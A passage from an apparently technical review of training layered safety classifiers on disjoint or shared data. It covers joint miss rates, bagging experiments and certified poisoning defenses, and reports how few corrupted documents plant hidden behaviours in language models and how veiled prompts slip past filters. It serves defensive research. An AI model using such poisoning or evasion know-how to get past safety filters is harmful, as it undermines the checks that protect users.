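| Average miss rate squared | 0.64% | 1.00% | 0.64% | 1.00% |
| Variation in difficulty | 1.44% | 2.25% | 3.24% | 4.41% |
| Shared sample | 2.24% | 0 | 0.44% | 0 |
| **Joint miss rate** | **4.32%** | **3.25%** | **4.32%** | **5.41%** |

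Dividing the data helps in the first case and hurts in the second, although the full-data layers have the same miss rates and the same correlation in both. A developer therefore can't decide whether to divide the data from the correlation between two existing layers alone. The developer also needs to know how much of that correlation comes from the shared sample. One way to estimate this is to train some pairs of layers on one sample and others on separate samples of the same size, then compare the correlations.

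### Layers that find different items hard

Independent samples cannot remove the variance term, but layers with different strengths can. Littlewood and Miller gave each version its own difficulty function in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). For layers A and B trained on independent samples, the result is

joint miss rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

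The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that 80% of harmful prompts are plain, 10% are veiled and 10% are in a rare language. Layer A misses 55% of the veiled prompts and 5% of the rest, while layer B misses 55% of the rare-language prompts and 5% of the rest. Each misses 10% overall. Two layers of type A jointly miss 3.25%, but A and B jointly miss 0.75%, less than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

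The advantage can be larger when attackers choose the prompts. If they send only veiled prompts, two type-A layers let through about 30%, while a type-A layer combined with a type-B layer lets through less than 3%.

If two layers of type A have the same joint miss rate as two layers of type B, then a mixed pair does at least as well as either, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so the average of θ_Aθ_B can't exceed the mean of the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². Salako and Strigini extended this result to layers that share influences during development. The result favors separate sourcing when both sources yield equally good classifiers.

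The guarantee no longer applies if one source is worse. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different but much weaker partner can make a pair worse. Suppose layer B instead misses 20% of veiled prompts and half of everything else. Its misses are negatively correlated with A's, but the pair still misses 3.35% of prompts, slightly more than two layers of type A would.

Training the layers on different sources also does not ensure that different items will be hard for each. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems that write and check software, notes that the covariance can't be negative if a single underlying difficulty drives both sets of failures. If veiled prompts are harder than plain ones for both layers, and nothing else affects difficulty, the layers' misses will be positively correlated even if their data have nothing in common.

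Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the same theory to intrusion detectors, which watch computer networks for attacks. They distinguish keeping two systems apart from choosing them for complementary strengths, which they call tailored diversity. They write that designers who only keep systems apart can at best hope for independent failures, while tailoring could in principle eliminate joint failures. Tailoring requires each system's miss rate for each type of attack, because an overall average does not show which attacks each system tends to miss. For filters trained on separate data, this suggests choosing the second filter's data to cover the attacks that the first misses most often.

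### When layers run in sequence

Many stacks run their layers one after another, so each layer receives only what the earlier ones let through. If the layers only read the input and always classify the same text the same way, their order does not affect what the stack blocks. Starting with a layer that needs little compute just reduces the total computation.

The order of the layers affects what a developer can learn from the logs. With two layers that each miss 10% of harmful items and a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the second layer misses 55% of the harmful items that reach it. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where the second of two positively dependent tests is less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first. A developer who looked only at the second layer's traffic might conclude that it was a poor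 classifier. To estimate its overall miss rate and its correlation with the first layer, the developer has to run both on the same items, including those that the first layer blocks.

The joint-miss formula also assumes that both layers judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this assumption fails when a layer changes the prompt, for instance by altering characters or adding an instruction before it. Later layers then judge a different text, so their miss and false-alarm rates on the original prompt may no longer apply. Their seven-layer stack included layers of this kind. Based on measurements of the individual layers, it was predicted to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83% when assembled.

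## Experiments comparing bootstrap samples, disjoint partitions and full data

The theory doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses when it trains on only part of the data, or how differently models behave when they train on different parts, so both have to be measured. Most experiments that do this come from general machine learning, on tasks such as recognizing letters, photographs and protein structures. They train a group of models on bootstrap samples, disjoint partitions or the full dataset, then combine the models' outputs by averaging or voting.

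### Bagging and dagging

Leo Breiman introduced bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", in 1996. Each model trains on its own bootstrap sample of N examples, drawn with replacement from a pool of N examples.

*Popular Ensemble Methods* (Opitz and Maclin, 1999) illustrates bootstrap sampling with eight numbered examples. One sample contains examples 2, 7, 8, 3, 7, 6, 3 and 1, so 3 and 7 appear twice and 4 and 5 are missing.

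The 37% of examples missing from a large bootstrap sample follows from the way the developer draws it. A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

Each model is therefore trained on about 63% of the distinct examples, and any two models share about 40% of the pool (0.63 × 0.63).

Breiman intended bagging for unstable learners such as decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, each chosen during training for how well it separates the classes. A small change in the training data can change the first test and therefore everything below it in the tree.

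Kai Ming Ting and Ian Witten (1997), in *Stacking Bagged and Dagged Models*, gave the name dagging to training one model on each part of a disjoint partition and taking a majority vote. They found that both bagging and dagging could help stable learners as well as unstable ones, and that training a further model to combine the predictions almost always did better than a plain vote.

Dagging gives each model less data as the number of models grows. With two models, each trains on 50% of the examples, not far below the 63% in a bootstrap sample. With ten, each trains on only 10%, while bagging still gives each model 63%.

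### Disjoint partitions and bags of the same size

Because of this difference in size, comparing ordinary bagging with dagging can't show whether disjointness matters. Chawla, Moore and colleagues, in *Bagging Is A Small-Data-Set Phenomenon*, made the training sets the same size. They wanted to know how best to split datasets too big for one computer's memory. A year later, they extended the experiments to neural networks in *Distributed learning with bagging-like performance* (2002).

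For a committee of k classifiers, they gave each classifier about 1/k of the data and formed the training sets in four ways:

- Disjoint partitions, which cut the shuffled pool into k parts.
- Small bags, which draw examples with replacement until the bag holds 1/k of the pool's size.
- Small bags without repeats, in which an example appears at most once per bag but can appear in several bags.
- Enlarged partitions, which add some duplicate examples to each disjoint part.

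The five small datasets in the 2002 study had between 5,404 and 20,000 examples. They covered speech sounds, satellite images, handwritten digits, mammograms and printed letters. The table gives the accuracy of C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. The last two columns, for trees that had access to the full pool, relate to a separate question discussed below.

| Dataset | Four trees, disjoint quarters | Four trees, small bags | One tree, all the data | 50 trees, full-size bags |
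|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 83.25% | 82.66% | 86.50% | 89.15% |
| Satellite images | 87.24% | 86.31% | 86.30% | 90.89% |
| Handwritten digits | 96.15% | 95.65% | 96.57% | 98.42% |
| Mammograms | 98.37% | 98.51% | 98.50% | 98.76% |
| Printed letters | 85.44% | 84.19% | 88.10% | 93.54% |

Disjoint quarters of the data beat small bags on four of the five datasets, by between 0.5 and 1.25 percentage points, and did slightly worse on the mammogram dataset. Forbidding repeats within a bag made little difference overall. The enlarged partitions generally did slightly better than the plain ones. Chawla and colleagues saw the same pattern on a protein dataset of 227,260 examples, where small bags did poorly.

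Some of this advantage probably arises because the committee trained on disjoint quarters sees more distinct examples. Four quarter-size bags amount to N draws with replacement from the pool, so together they contain only about 63% of the distinct examples, while four disjoint quarters contain all of them.

With neural networks, the two methods performed about equally well. Disjoint quarters did better on satellite images and letters and worse on the other three datasets, but the difference was never more than half a point. "Match or beat" is therefore a fair summary of the results for trees, but the network results support only "match".

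The mammogram results are weak evidence either way. Only 260 of the 11,183 cases were positive, so a classifier that called every case negative would be 97.7% accurate. Overall accuracy would be a similarly poor measure of how many harmful items a safety classifier misses if such items were rare in the test set.

### Divided committees and one model trained on everything

Chawla and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion, that a committee trained on disjoint parts of the data should do better than a single classifier trained on all of it. Their results on small datasets don't support this. In the table, four trees each trained on a quarter of the data did worse than one tree trained on all of it in four cases out of five.

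In *Creating Ensembles of Classifiers*, Chawla, Eschrich and Hall compared a single tree trained on all the data with trees trained on two to nine random partitions of it. Across seven datasets, the single tree was significantly better on four and significantly worse on one, with no clear difference on the other two. The largest gap was on printed letters, where the single tree scored 88.10% and two trees trained on halves of the data scored 83.54%.

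On the large protein task, a committee of eight trees, each trained on a disjoint eighth of the data, was more accurate than one tree trained on all of it. The task was to label each amino acid in a protein as part of a helix, a sheet or a coil, given 340 numbers describing it and its neighbors. The training set had about 3.6 million amino acids, and the test set had 38,423 from proteins that entered the public database in July 2000. The tree trained on all the data labeled 75.72% correctly. The trees trained on an eighth averaged 71.21%, which is 4.5 points lower, but voting together raised their accuracy by almost eight points, to 79.1%.

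However, this compares a committee of eight trees with a single tree. A fairer comparison would be with eight varied trees that had access to all the data, but growing one tree on the full set took about 30 days, so Chawla and colleagues did not build that committee. On the small datasets, where full-size bagging was feasible, it beat the divided committees every time, although it also used many more trees.

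A follow-up study, *Learning Ensembles from Bites* (2004), suggests why dividing the data can help trees so much. Chawla, Hall and colleagues tested on proteins chosen to be unrelated to the 209,529 training examples. A single tree got 96.7% of its training examples right but only 52.2% of the test examples, so it had mostly memorized the training data. Ensembles of trees trained on parts of the data got at least 64% of the test examples right, even though many of the individual trees were right less than half the time.

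In the same study, a single tree trained on all 149,982 examples of seven types of forest cover scored 93.2% and beat every committee trained on small samples from separate partitions. The researchers had split the data into eight partitions and, within each, trained hundreds of trees on samples of only 800 examples. The rarest type had 670 examples in total, or about 83 per partition, so each sample would hold three or four of them on average. Larger samples helped, but only committees that could draw them from the whole pool overtook the single tree. Chawla and colleagues suspect that the partitions held too few examples of the rare types.

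The number of members matters as much as how the data is divided. In 2002 the team randomly split the letters dataset in half and trained a tree on each half. They then repeatedly reshuffled and split the data again, adding two more trees each time.

| Number of trees, each on half the data | Accuracy on printed letters |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83.6% |
| 4 | 89.2% |
| 6 | 91.2% |
| 8 | 91.9% |
| 10 | 92.3% |

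One tree trained on all the data scores 88.1%, which is much better than two trees trained on half the data each but worse than four trees. With two trees, every disagreement is a tie. The researchers broke ties in favor of whichever class was more common in training, which is little better than choosing at random when 26 letters are about equally common. A two-layer safety stack using the any-flag rule doesn't have this problem because it blocks whenever the layers disagree, so the accuracy of a two-tree vote is a poor guide to what such a stack would catch.

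### Deep networks trained from scratch

Experiments with deep neural networks, the many-layered kind behind current language models, gave a different result. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) trained groups of four or five image classifiers and averaged their outputs. In one arrangement, every network trained on all the images but started from different random weights. In another, the networks started from the same weights but trained on different bootstrap samples. A third varied both the starting weights and the samples.

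CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The networks in the table were standard designs at the time.

| Task and network | One network | Different weights, all the data | Same weights, bootstrap samples | Different weights and bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 77.06% | 80.72% | 78.40% | 78.95% |
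| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.19% | 66.51% | 62.11% | 61.73% |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.79% | 59.94% | 57.46% | 57.39% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.90% | 64.08% | 55.02% | 60.51% |

Training every network on all the data gave the best result in each case. In the last row, bagging from identical weights did worse than a single network.

A bootstrap sample lacks some of the full dataset's examples and repeats others. To separate these two effects, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the original set. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did with bootstrap samples, so the missing examples were the main cause of the drop.

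Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, independently found that bagging made their ensembles worse. They explain that training can reach many different solutions depending on the starting weights, so randomizing those weights and the order of examples already produces enough variety. They therefore trained every network on the full training set. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 20.5% with two, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

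*On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) has the most thorough comparison, covering seven combinations of network and dataset with ensembles of 8 to 40 members. Bagging lowered the ensemble's accuracy in all seven. The loss was largest for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble scored 79.3% with full data and 77.1% with bootstrap samples. It was smallest for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, where accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.9%. This was the only text task and the closest of the seven to a safety classifier's job.

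The bagged ensembles still beat a single network trained on all the data in five of the seven combinations, and fell short by 0.2 points or less in the other two. The gain came from having several networks, but a researcher who compared only the bagged ensemble with the single network would have attributed it to resampling the data.

None of these three studies trained deep networks on disjoint halves. Each network would train on 50% of the examples, instead of 63% under bagging, so it would probably lose more accuracy. The two training sets would share no examples, which might make the networks disagree more.

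### When averaging divided models costs little

Statisticians have worked out how far one can divide a dataset before an average of the separate models gets worse than one model trained on everything. Yuchen Zhang, John Duchi and Martin Wainwright (2013), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, split N examples among k computers, fitted a model on each and averaged the fitted parameters. Leaving out constants, they showed that the squared error is at most about

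1/N + (k/N)²

The first term is the error of a single model trained on all N examples. The second is the error added by dividing the data, which comes from the bias of models fitted to small samples. Averaging can't remove that bias. The two terms are equal when k is the square root of N, which is about 316 models for 100,000 examples, so by this formula splitting the data in two adds negligible error.

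The result requires a smooth loss with a single lowest point and a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grow. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Even when they are met, the result shows only that the average does as well as the single model, not that it does better.

*Divide and Conquer Kernel Ridge Regression* (2013), by the same three researchers, extended the analysis to a more flexible kind of model, which uses a penalty to keep its predictions smooth. Each model has to use the weak penalty that would suit the whole dataset, not the stronger one that would suit its own part. It then overfits its part, which gives it low bias and high variance, and averaging removes much of the variance. Chawla and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2004 when they left their trees unpruned, expecting the vote to compensate for overfitting.

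This advice doesn't apply to an any-flag stack, because the stack doesn't average its layers' scores. A developer who divides data among filters would have to tune each filter to work well on its own.

*Bagging in Overparameterized Learning* (Pratik Patil, Jin-Hong Du and Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla, 2023) studies models with more parameters than training examples, which are closer to neural networks. It derives the exact error of averaged linear regressions trained on disjoint parts of the data or on random samples that can overlap. Its formulas apply to the earlier example of an unstable learner, a regression with 1,000 input variables and 1,200 examples. Here each model in an ensemble trains on 600 examples, so two random samples share about 300.

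| Arrangement | Expected error |
|---|---|
| One model, all 1,200 examples | 1.25 |
| Two models, disjoint halves | 0.47 |
| Two models, overlapping samples | 0.56 |
| Four models, overlapping samples | 0.45 |
| Very many models, overlapping samples | 0.34 |

With only two models, disjoint halves are better than overlapping samples, because the models' errors are less alike. But a developer who can train four or more models does better by letting the samples overlap, because disjoint parts have to shrink as models are added and overlapping samples don't. Cutting the 1,200 examples into three disjoint parts would raise the error again, to about 0.50, and cutting them into four would raise it to about 0.57.

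### Why trees and deep networks gave different results

The studies seem to disagree partly because they used different baselines. Chawla and colleagues mostly compared divided committees with equally small bags or with a single tree. The deep-network researchers compared bagging with an equally large ensemble trained on all the data. Their comparison is more useful for a developer who will run several classifiers anyway.

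The learners also differ in where their variety comes from. C4.5 always grows the same tree from the same data, so a committee trained that way is no better than one tree. Changing the data is one of the few ways to make the trees differ. Deep networks already differ because of their random starting weights, so withholding data lowers their accuracy and adds little variety.

Small neural networks fall in between. Opitz and Maclin trained ensembles of 25 small networks on each of 23 datasets, most with fewer than 4,000 examples. Bagging had lower error than training on the full data with random starting weights on 13 datasets, higher error on 7, and the same error on 3. The overall difference was not significant. Resampling can therefore work with neural networks, but it seems to become a disadvantage when they are large and need a lot of data.

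Training on disjoint partitions works when combining the models gains more accuracy than each one loses by training on less data. This depends less on dataset size than one might expect. Dividing 3.6 million examples into eight partitions worked well, even though a tree trained on one partition was clearly worse than a tree trained on everything. Chawla and colleagues point out that even millions of examples can be sparse when each has 340 features. The gain from combining was large for these trees, which overfit badly and were combined by a vote of all eight.

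Safety stacks have few of these advantages. They usually contain a handful of layers, not dozens, and the trained layers are mostly neural networks. Developers fine-tune these layers from pretrained models, whereas the networks in these experiments started from random weights, and this difference could matter.

### Joint errors

A developer using the any-flag rule needs to know how often all the layers miss the same harmful item. These studies mostly report the accuracy of an average or a vote, which doesn't show how often that happens. Chawla and colleagues came close by plotting how much pairs of trees agreed, but they counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Hauptvogel and Igel also came close by calculating how often each pair of networks was wrong on the same input, but they used the result to decide how much weight to give each network.

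Lee and colleagues reported "oracle accuracy", the share of images that at least one network in the group classifies correctly. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share that every network gets wrong.

| Task and network | One network wrong | All wrong: different weights, all the data | All wrong: same weights, bootstrap samples | All wrong: different weights and bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
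| CIFAR-10, four small networks | 22.9% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-100, four networks | 39.8% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| ImageNet, five CaffeNets | 43.2% | 29.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, five Network in Network models | 41.1% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 27.1% |

Bagging didn't clearly reduce joint errors in any row, and in some it raised them considerably. Any diversity the bootstrap samples added didn't make up for the networks' lower accuracy. Joint errors were also far more common than they would be if the networks' errors were independent. With full data, four CIFAR-10 networks that were each wrong on 22.9% of images were all wrong on 10.1%, compared with about 0.3% if their errors were independent.

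Joint errors on photographs only roughly indicate how often safety classifiers would miss the same harmful requests. The photograph tasks have many classes, and oracle accuracy counts an example as correct if any network gets it right, without penalizing the other networks' wrong answers. A safety layer that flagged half of all traffic at random would score very well on this measure because it would catch half of the harmful requests the other layers missed, but it would also block half of all harmless requests.

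## Systems that keep partitions disjoint to contain bad or private records

Some developers divide training data to limit how much any one record can affect the finished system. Someone may have planted the record, or it may describe a person who expects privacy or may ask for its deletion. A disjoint partition limits this effect because each record trains only one model. Researchers who built systems this way expected to lose some accuracy and measured the loss.

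### One bad record, one vote

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defense based on dagging, which trains models on disjoint parts of the data and takes their majority vote. A hash, a fixed calculation on an example's own content, assigns each training example to one of k partitions. For images, the remainder after dividing the sum of the pixel values by k determines the partition.

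Assigning examples to partitions by hash limits the effect of an attacker who can add or remove them. Each insertion or removal changes one partition, so it changes one model and at most one vote. If the partition depended on an example's position in a list, inserting one example could move every later example to a different partition and change all k models.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 35 vote for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 5 for other classes. The worst thing a bad record can do is switch one vote from cat to dog, which narrows the gap from 25 votes to 23. After 12 bad records the gap is still 1 and the answer is still "cat". In general,

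bad records tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote subtracted from the gap first if a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and inserts another, possibly in a different partition.

This number is a certificate that no choice of bad records up to that number can change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the ensemble gets right and would still get right after a given number of records were inserted or deleted.

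### The price in accuracy

More partitions allow a larger gap in votes but leave each model with fewer examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reran the method on three image tasks in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, and the table gives their results.

| Task | Partitions | Images per model | Average single model | Vote, clean data | Certified, 1 bad record | Certified, 10 bad records |
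|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.9% | 95.8% | 95.7% | at least 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.2% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 44.3% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 74.5% | 88.8% | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 34.7% | 55.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 50 images can train a usable model, so dividing the data 1,200 ways lowers accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 lowers accuracy on clean data by 14 points. Using 250 partitions does better only against larger attacks. With 20 bad records, it certifies 34.0% of the photographs, compared with 19.4% for 50 partitions.

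A safety stack has only a few layers, so results with few partitions are more relevant. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained networks on 1.28 million shrunken ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. One network trained on all the photographs was right 52.5% of the time. A vote of three networks, each trained on a third of them, was right 35.9% of the time, and a vote of sixteen was right 18.3% of the time.

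Wang and Feizi also made the networks narrower as k rose, to save computing time, but this explains little of the loss. A network as narrow as those they used for four partitions scored 50.7% when trained on all the data, while the four-partition vote scored 32.1%. The number of classes probably matters more. When an answer counted as right if the true class was among the top 100 guesses, the three-way division lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points. A filter with only two classes, "harmful" and "harmless", may therefore lose much less than 17 points.

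Sharing what the models can learn without labels also reduces the loss of accuracy. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi trained one feature extractor on all the images without their labels, then trained each partition's classifier on top of it. With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 90.9%. But this version protects only against changed labels, because a planted image could influence the shared extractor and, through it, every classifier.

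### Private and deletable records

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) uses disjoint partitions to protect the people described in a dataset. Its method, PATE, trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data. The teachers vote on the label of each public example, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts before picking the label with the most. One person's record can change only one teacher's vote, and the noise hides a change that small. A "student" model then learns from these labeled examples, and only the student is released.

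With 250 teachers, the average teacher classified 83.9% of handwritten digits correctly and the noisy vote 93.2%, compared with 99.2% for one model trained on all the data. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 83.2%, 87.8% and 92.8%. The students did better than the votes they learned from, at 98.0% on digits and 90.7% on house numbers, because they also learned from unlabeled public images, so much of the recovered accuracy came from extra data rather than from combining the teachers.

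*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA training, a method for deleting records from trained models. The developer divides the data into disjoint shards and trains one model on each. When a person withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Saving copies of each model during training shortens retraining further, because it can restart from the last copy saved before the model was trained on the record.

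| Task | Shards | Accuracy lost compared with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records and house numbers | 20 | under 2 points |
| Simple tasks, including digits | more than 20 | over 5 points |
| ImageNet, right class among top five guesses | 20 | about 19 points |
| CIFAR-100, starting from a model trained on ImageNet | 10 | about 4 points |

Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the losses to having too few examples of each class in each shard. The models in the last row had already learned general visual features from another dataset, just as guard models have already learned language before fine-tuning.

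Deleting records with less retraining would also help a developer who discovers mislabeled or planted records after training a safety stack. If the stack has two layers trained on separate halves of the data, removing one record means retraining one layer on half the pool, which is about a quarter of the work of retraining two full-data layers. The advantage shrinks quickly if the bad records are scattered, because the developer has to retrain both layers when both halves are affected. Five records chosen at random will affect both halves 94% of the time.

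### How much data each member needs

Later work suggests that strict disjointness is not essential. Finite Aggregation, a method by Wang and colleagues, cuts the data into k × d small parts and gives each part to d of k × d models. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and each record still reaches 1/k of the models, but the models' training sets overlap.

The overlap gives a better certificate because some of the d models that share a bad record will already have been wrong without it, so they have no correct vote to lose. Deep Partition Aggregation has to assume that each bad record moves a full vote from the right answer to the rival. Finite Aggregation can instead count how many of the d models would have voted correctly. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy against 10 bad records from 46.4% to 50.3%, with no loss on clean data. It required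 training 1,600 models instead of 50.

The number of partitions may also have been higher than necessary. The original certificate assumes that one bad record can change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many changed labels each model could withstand. On CIFAR-10, 10 partitions certified up to 26.5% more changed labels for the median image than 1,000 partitions did under the old assumption. Their main results are for idealized, infinitely wide networks and cover only changed labels.

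In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defense trained on N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n bad ones. The reasoning is that with N/n bad examples in the training data, a random sample of n would contain about one on average, so a learner could rarely get enough clean data. They proved this for several simplified problems, but not in general.

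By this rule, a pool of 100,000 examples could tolerate tens of bad records if a model needs 10,000 examples, and hundreds if it needs 1,000. Training methods that need less data should therefore improve robustness. When Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, their models needed less data. The researchers could then use more partitions at the same accuracy, and the number of bad records they could certify against doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on traffic signs. The limit also varies by input. If a classifier needs many examples to recognize a veiled harmful request, its classification of that request would be easier to corrupt than its classification of a plain one.

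### Two layers instead of fifty voters

A two-layer stack under the any-flag rule gets only half of this protection. If the layers train on separate halves of the data and a bad record teaches one of them to miss some kind of harmful request, the other layer catches those requests as often as before, because it never saw the record. One bad record therefore can't let through any item that both layers would otherwise have flagged.

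In the earlier example, two half-data layers each missed 10% of harmful prompts and jointly missed 3.25%. Both layers therefore caught 83.25%, and no single bad record could let those prompts through, because it would reach only one layer. Only one layer caught another 13.5%, so a bad record in that layer's half could let them through. If the layers had trained on the same data, the record would have reached both, and no catch would be guaranteed.

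Keeping partitions disjoint does not protect the stack from false alarms. If training on a bad record makes one layer flag a kind of harmless request, the stack blocks those requests even if the other layer would allow them. This is a realistic risk for guard models. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that corrupting 1% of a guard model's training data raised its false-alarm rate on a broad range of harmless inputs to as much as 88%.

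Blocking an item only when both layers flag it would reverse the problem, protecting decisions about harmless items but not about harmful ones. A majority vote of three layers protects both kinds of decision from a single bad record when all three layers agree on the item, but each layer gets only a third of the training data.

### How many bad records are enough

Real bad records may come in batches, so it matters how many it takes to change a model's behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number hardly depends on the size of the dataset. In their tests, 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with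 100 documents. The absolute number also mattered most when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model for Roblox's guard model, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

If safety classifiers behave similarly, diluting bad records in a large training set offers little protection, but splitting the set helps somewhat. A random split would put about 125 of 250 bad records in each half, so an attacker would need about twice as many to affect both layers. It is unclear whether 125 would be enough to affect a layer, since that is between the number that failed and the number that worked.

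Wang and Feizi's experiments suggest that this protection runs out quickly when there are few partitions. They measured how often corrupted training images led an ensemble to give the attacker's chosen answer.

| Corrupted images, out of 1.28 million | One model | Vote of 3 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70% | 54% | 23% |
| 128 | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| 1,281 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A language-model experiment with more partitions had better results. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compares one small model trained on a full set of human preference data with a vote of 20 models, each trained on a separate part. With 10% of the data corrupted, attacks succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time against the single model, depending on the target and settings, and at most 3% of the time against the 20 models. Corrupting 10% of the data goes far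 beyond what any certificate for 20 models could cover, but each model saw only about a twentieth of the bad records. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of dividing the data from that of voting, because it doesn't include a vote of 20 models each trained on all the data.

### Near-copies and shared mistakes

The certificate counts records, but mistakes in safety data often affect many records at once. If a pool contains ten slightly reworded copies of one mislabeled prompt, a hash assigns each copy to a half independently, and the chance that all ten land in the same half is 1 in 512. Otherwise, both layers train on at least one copy. A random split also spreads a labeler's systematic mistakes across both halves.

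A developer can fix both problems by dividing the data in larger units, so that near-copies stay together in one half and so does each labeler's work. One bad group can then corrupt only one layer. Papernot and colleagues note that their method allows such non-random divisions, for example when different institutions hold the data. If labeling mistakes run through the whole pool, the developer still needs separately sourced data. And if both layers share a base model, a bad document in its pretraining data can affect both, however the fine-tuning data is divided.

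### When containment is worth the lost accuracy

Training two classifiers on disjoint data limits the damage from a bad batch that nobody has noticed, and this benefit is separate from lower error correlation. A test on ordinary harmful prompts may not reveal it, because a pair trained on disjoint data can have the same miss rates and error correlation as a pair trained on shared data.

This can justify dividing the data even when doing so raises the ordinary joint miss rate. In the earlier example with wide variation in difficulty, dividing the data raised that rate from 4.32% to 5.41%. Suppose a bad batch causes every layer trained on it to miss a type of request that makes up 5% of harmful traffic. Two layers trained on all the data would then jointly miss about 9.1% of harmful requests. If the whole batch falls in one half of the data and the layer trained on the other half still catches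 90% of that type, the two layers would jointly miss about 5.6%.

With these numbers, dividing the data lowers the expected joint miss rate if the chance of such a batch is above about 24%. If the affected type makes up 10% of harmful traffic, the threshold falls to about 12%. Few developers could estimate the chance of such a batch well, but those who buy labels from many contractors or train on user reports have more reason to worry about it than those who write and check their own examples.

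## Measured accuracy of harmful-content classifiers on less data and on other sources

How much a safety classifier loses when a developer halves its training data depends on its learning curve, which gives error as a function of the number of training examples, n. Learning curves often roughly follow a power law:

e(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

Here c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, a scales the error that more data can remove, and b sets how quickly that error shrinks as n grows. Halving n multiplies the removable error by 2^b and leaves c unchanged.

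Suppose a classifier's miss rate for one category of harm, at a fixed false-alarm rate, is 0.03 + 1.5·n^(−0.35), where n is the number of harmful examples in that category. These numbers are illustrative. With 10,000 examples the miss rate is 9.0%, and with 5,000 it is 10.6%. More data can reduce only the part of the miss rate above 3%. Each halving of the data increases that part by about 27%, which raises the total miss rate less when that part is already small.

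| Harmful examples in the category | Miss rate with all of them | Miss rate with half | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.4% | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 10.6% | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.46 |

The last column assumes that two layers trained on all the examples have an error correlation of 0.5. With a million examples, a slight fall in the correlation makes up for the accuracy lost by training on separate data, but with a thousand it has to fall by almost a third, and by more for categories with even fewer examples.

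### Data scaling in Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's two classifiers for chemical-weapons information provide some of the best evidence that more data helps. A language model without safety training wrote questions on each topic in Sharma and colleagues' list, which they call a constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out refusals. The researchers then translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. They also added ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.

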